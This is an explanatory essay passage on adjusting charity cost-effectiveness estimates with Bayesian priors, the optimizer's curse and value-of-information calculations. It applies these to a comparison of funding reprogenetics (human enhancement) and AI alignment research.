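A donor shouldn't take the result at face value, even if every input is their best guess. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in its post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would rightly choose the second, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is better than usual. A rough estimate that one charity is far better than another is also weak evidence, so a donor should combine it with their prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing the estimate.

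Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the original estimate, and the less reliable one gets less weight. Cost-effectiveness can vary by large multiples, so it is easier to do this with logarithms. Let m be the prior's centre, x the estimate, s the spread of the prior and e the error of the estimate, all in powers of ten. Then:

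adjusted estimate = m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose someone estimates that enhancement is 100 times as cost-effective as alignment, so x = 2, with an error of two orders of magnitude. The donor's prior is that the two are about equally good (m = 0), with a spread of half an order of magnitude, which means that the true ratio is very likely to be between a tenth and ten. Then:

2 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 4) = 0.118, and 10^0.118 ≈ 1.3

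The prior reduces an apparent hundredfold advantage to 1.3. It shrinks the base case less because that estimate is less extreme and less uncertain. If each range in the sensitivity table is a 90% interval, the inputs are independent, and the hazard stays at 5%, the combined error is about one order of magnitude, and the same prior reduces enhancement's advantage from 4.4 to 1.3.

Karnofsky warns that an arbitrary discount, such as multiplying an estimate by 10% to be cautious, may still leave it far too optimistic, because the right discount depends on how rough and how extreme the estimate is. On a linear scale, with a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, a claimed benefit of X with an error as large as X shrinks to X / (X² + 1). When X is above 1, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows, from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

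David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, showed how much depends on the prior. He started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this figure described a charity in the top 5%. He then tried two spreads of cost-effectiveness for the middle 95% of charities, neither based on data. A typical charity saves a life for about $4,500 if the spread is four orders of magnitude, and for about $260 if it is one.

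The same problem arises here:

| Spread of the prior | 100 times better, error of two orders | 4.4 times better, error of one order |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| One order | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Two orders | 10 | 3.3 |

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that effective altruists rarely have the data to justify any row of such a table. To set a prior properly, a funder would need many past projects with both an estimate and a measured result. Without them, adjusting estimates by formula can give the false impression that the uncertainty has been dealt with. Karnofsky partly agrees. He thinks explicit calculations can seldom make the adjustment well, and prefers to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it.

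A sceptical prior can therefore be as arbitrary as an optimistic estimate. No track record shows that the two grants are equally good, and parity is just a convenient starting point. For a donor who has to pick one grant, the centre of the prior matters more than its spread. Shrinking the ratio towards a prior centred on parity can bring it close to one but never past it, so the ranking stays the same. If the donor starts out believing that enhancement is probably a third as good as alignment, enhancement ends up about half as good in the base case.

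Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky, also pointed out that cost-effectiveness can't exactly follow a bell curve on a log scale, because some projects do harm and negative numbers have no logarithm. Donors who use the formula for enhancement should therefore account separately for the risk that it does harm. If the expected good and harm nearly cancel out, an advantage that survived the shrinking can disappear.

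A related problem affects donors who compare many causes. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains why the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. A donor who picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose ten grants are equally good and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The best-looking grant will typically appear about 35 times better than it is. This figure comes from the same 1.54 standard deviations that the selection formula gives for the best of ten embryos, but here the whole gain is error.

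Karnofsky and Coverage Critic both give a conclusion more weight when several unrelated methods support it. Two calculations that use different formulas but the same guess about the hazard are not independent. For enhancement, a list of laboratory steps and a study of past grants would be closer to independent evidence about the cost of a year than two forecasts by people who work on reprogenetics.

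### Errors that recur

Some mistakes inflate these estimates without showing up as uncertainty. The most common is using an average value where the decision depends on the marginal value. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that it divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in the field. In a field of 3,000 with logarithmic returns, that overstates the value of the next career about eightfold. The sign of this error in a spreadsheet is that multiplying the value of one more person by the size of the field gives exactly the field's total benefit. *Introducing Impact List* says that its estimates don't yet distinguish average from marginal value.

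Another error is to credit one grant with the whole benefit of a field. Adding up what every funder could claim on the same basis reveals the error. If lab-made eggs, chromosome sorting and better polygenic scores are all necessary, the funder of each could say that reprogenetics would have failed without them and claim its whole benefit, so the claims would total three times the true benefit. Sempere suggests a crude way of sharing the credit, which is to reduce an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps a result needs.

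The base-case price of $100 million for each year of acceleration can only apply to the first year or so. At that price, $1 billion would bring a technology that is ten years away into use today. Experiments and safety tests take time whatever the budget, so the price per year must rise well before spending reaches $1 billion.

Estimates also often assume that the project succeeds, as the unadjusted results of *The benefit of intervening sooner* do. Those results are 43 microdooms per million dollars, about five times the base case of 8.5. A quick test is to check whether the calculation includes the chance of failure. If it doesn't, the result is the value of a successful project rather than the expected value of a grant.

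Correcting only one side of the comparison is a harder mistake to spot. The figure of 5.8 microdooms for an alignment career is based on the assumption that alignment research can remove 20 percentage points of risk if enough people do it. A critic of enhancement who insists on the 20% discount should be willing to question that assumption too. If alignment research has only a one-in-five chance of achieving that much, and otherwise achieves nothing, the alignment figure falls from 1.9 to 0.4.

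### Splitting the money or buying information

Diminishing returns give a large funder a reason to split its money between the two causes. A rough calculation assumes that returns are logarithmic and that alignment already has $1.8 billion a year and the relevant part of reprogenetics $100 million. At a 5% hazard, and after accounting for harm, the next million dollars averts 3.4 microdooms if spent on enhancement and 1.5 if spent on alignment. The funder should therefore give the first $120 million to enhancement, which makes the marginal returns equal, and then give enhancement about 11% of any further money. A budget of $500 million would be split into roughly $160 million for enhancement and $340 million for alignment. At a 10% hazard, the next million averts less in enhancement than in alignment, so enhancement should get nothing until alignment has received much more money.

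Before committing such sums, a funder could pay for more information. Suppose a donor with $100 million accepts the base case but thinks a year of acceleration is equally likely to cost $100 million or $1 billion. Without more information, giving everything to enhancement averts 187 microdooms on average, slightly more than alignment's 155. If a $2 million study could determine the true cost, the donor would fund enhancement if the cost was low and alignment if it was high, averting 243 on average with the remaining $98 million. The study is therefore worth about 28 microdooms per million dollars, far more than either grant. A study that was right only three-quarters of the time would still be worth about 9 per million.

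The study has value in that calculation because its result could change what the donor does. At a 20% hazard, enhancement is the worse option at either price, so the study is worthless. It is also worthless to a donor who is sure that more alignment research is useless and is considering no other option.

A funder can get some information cheaply. In July 2022, Open Philanthropy's *National Academy of Sciences — Gametogenesis Workshop* recorded a grant of $225,000 for a workshop on making eggs and sperm in the laboratory. The base-case programme would cost more than 400 times as much. A workshop won't settle how much a year of acceleration costs, but it could show which steps scientists expect to be slowest.

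*Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* suggests experiments that would also test whether the technology can work. Researchers could try chromosome selection in cattle, where they can largely ignore epigenetic marks, and see whether traits improve as much as the formulas predict. They could inject a full set of 23 separated human chromosomes into an egg and check whether a normal nucleus forms. Another question is how much DNA damage builds up while cells grow in a dish. A 20-year-old man's sperm may carry a couple of dozen new mutations, while stem cells grown for several months might carry hundreds. If nobody can reduce that number, methods that need many rounds of cell growth may never be safe enough to use, and the 20% estimate of the chance that the plan is needed and works would be too high.

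A funder could pay for these tests first and for a larger programme only if the results are good. The first stage should be large enough to answer the question, and the funder should decide in advance which result would end the programme. At a 5% annual hazard, a year's delay from staging would reduce the programme's value by only about 5%. That loss is small compared with the risk of spending $100 million on a year that would really cost $1 billion.
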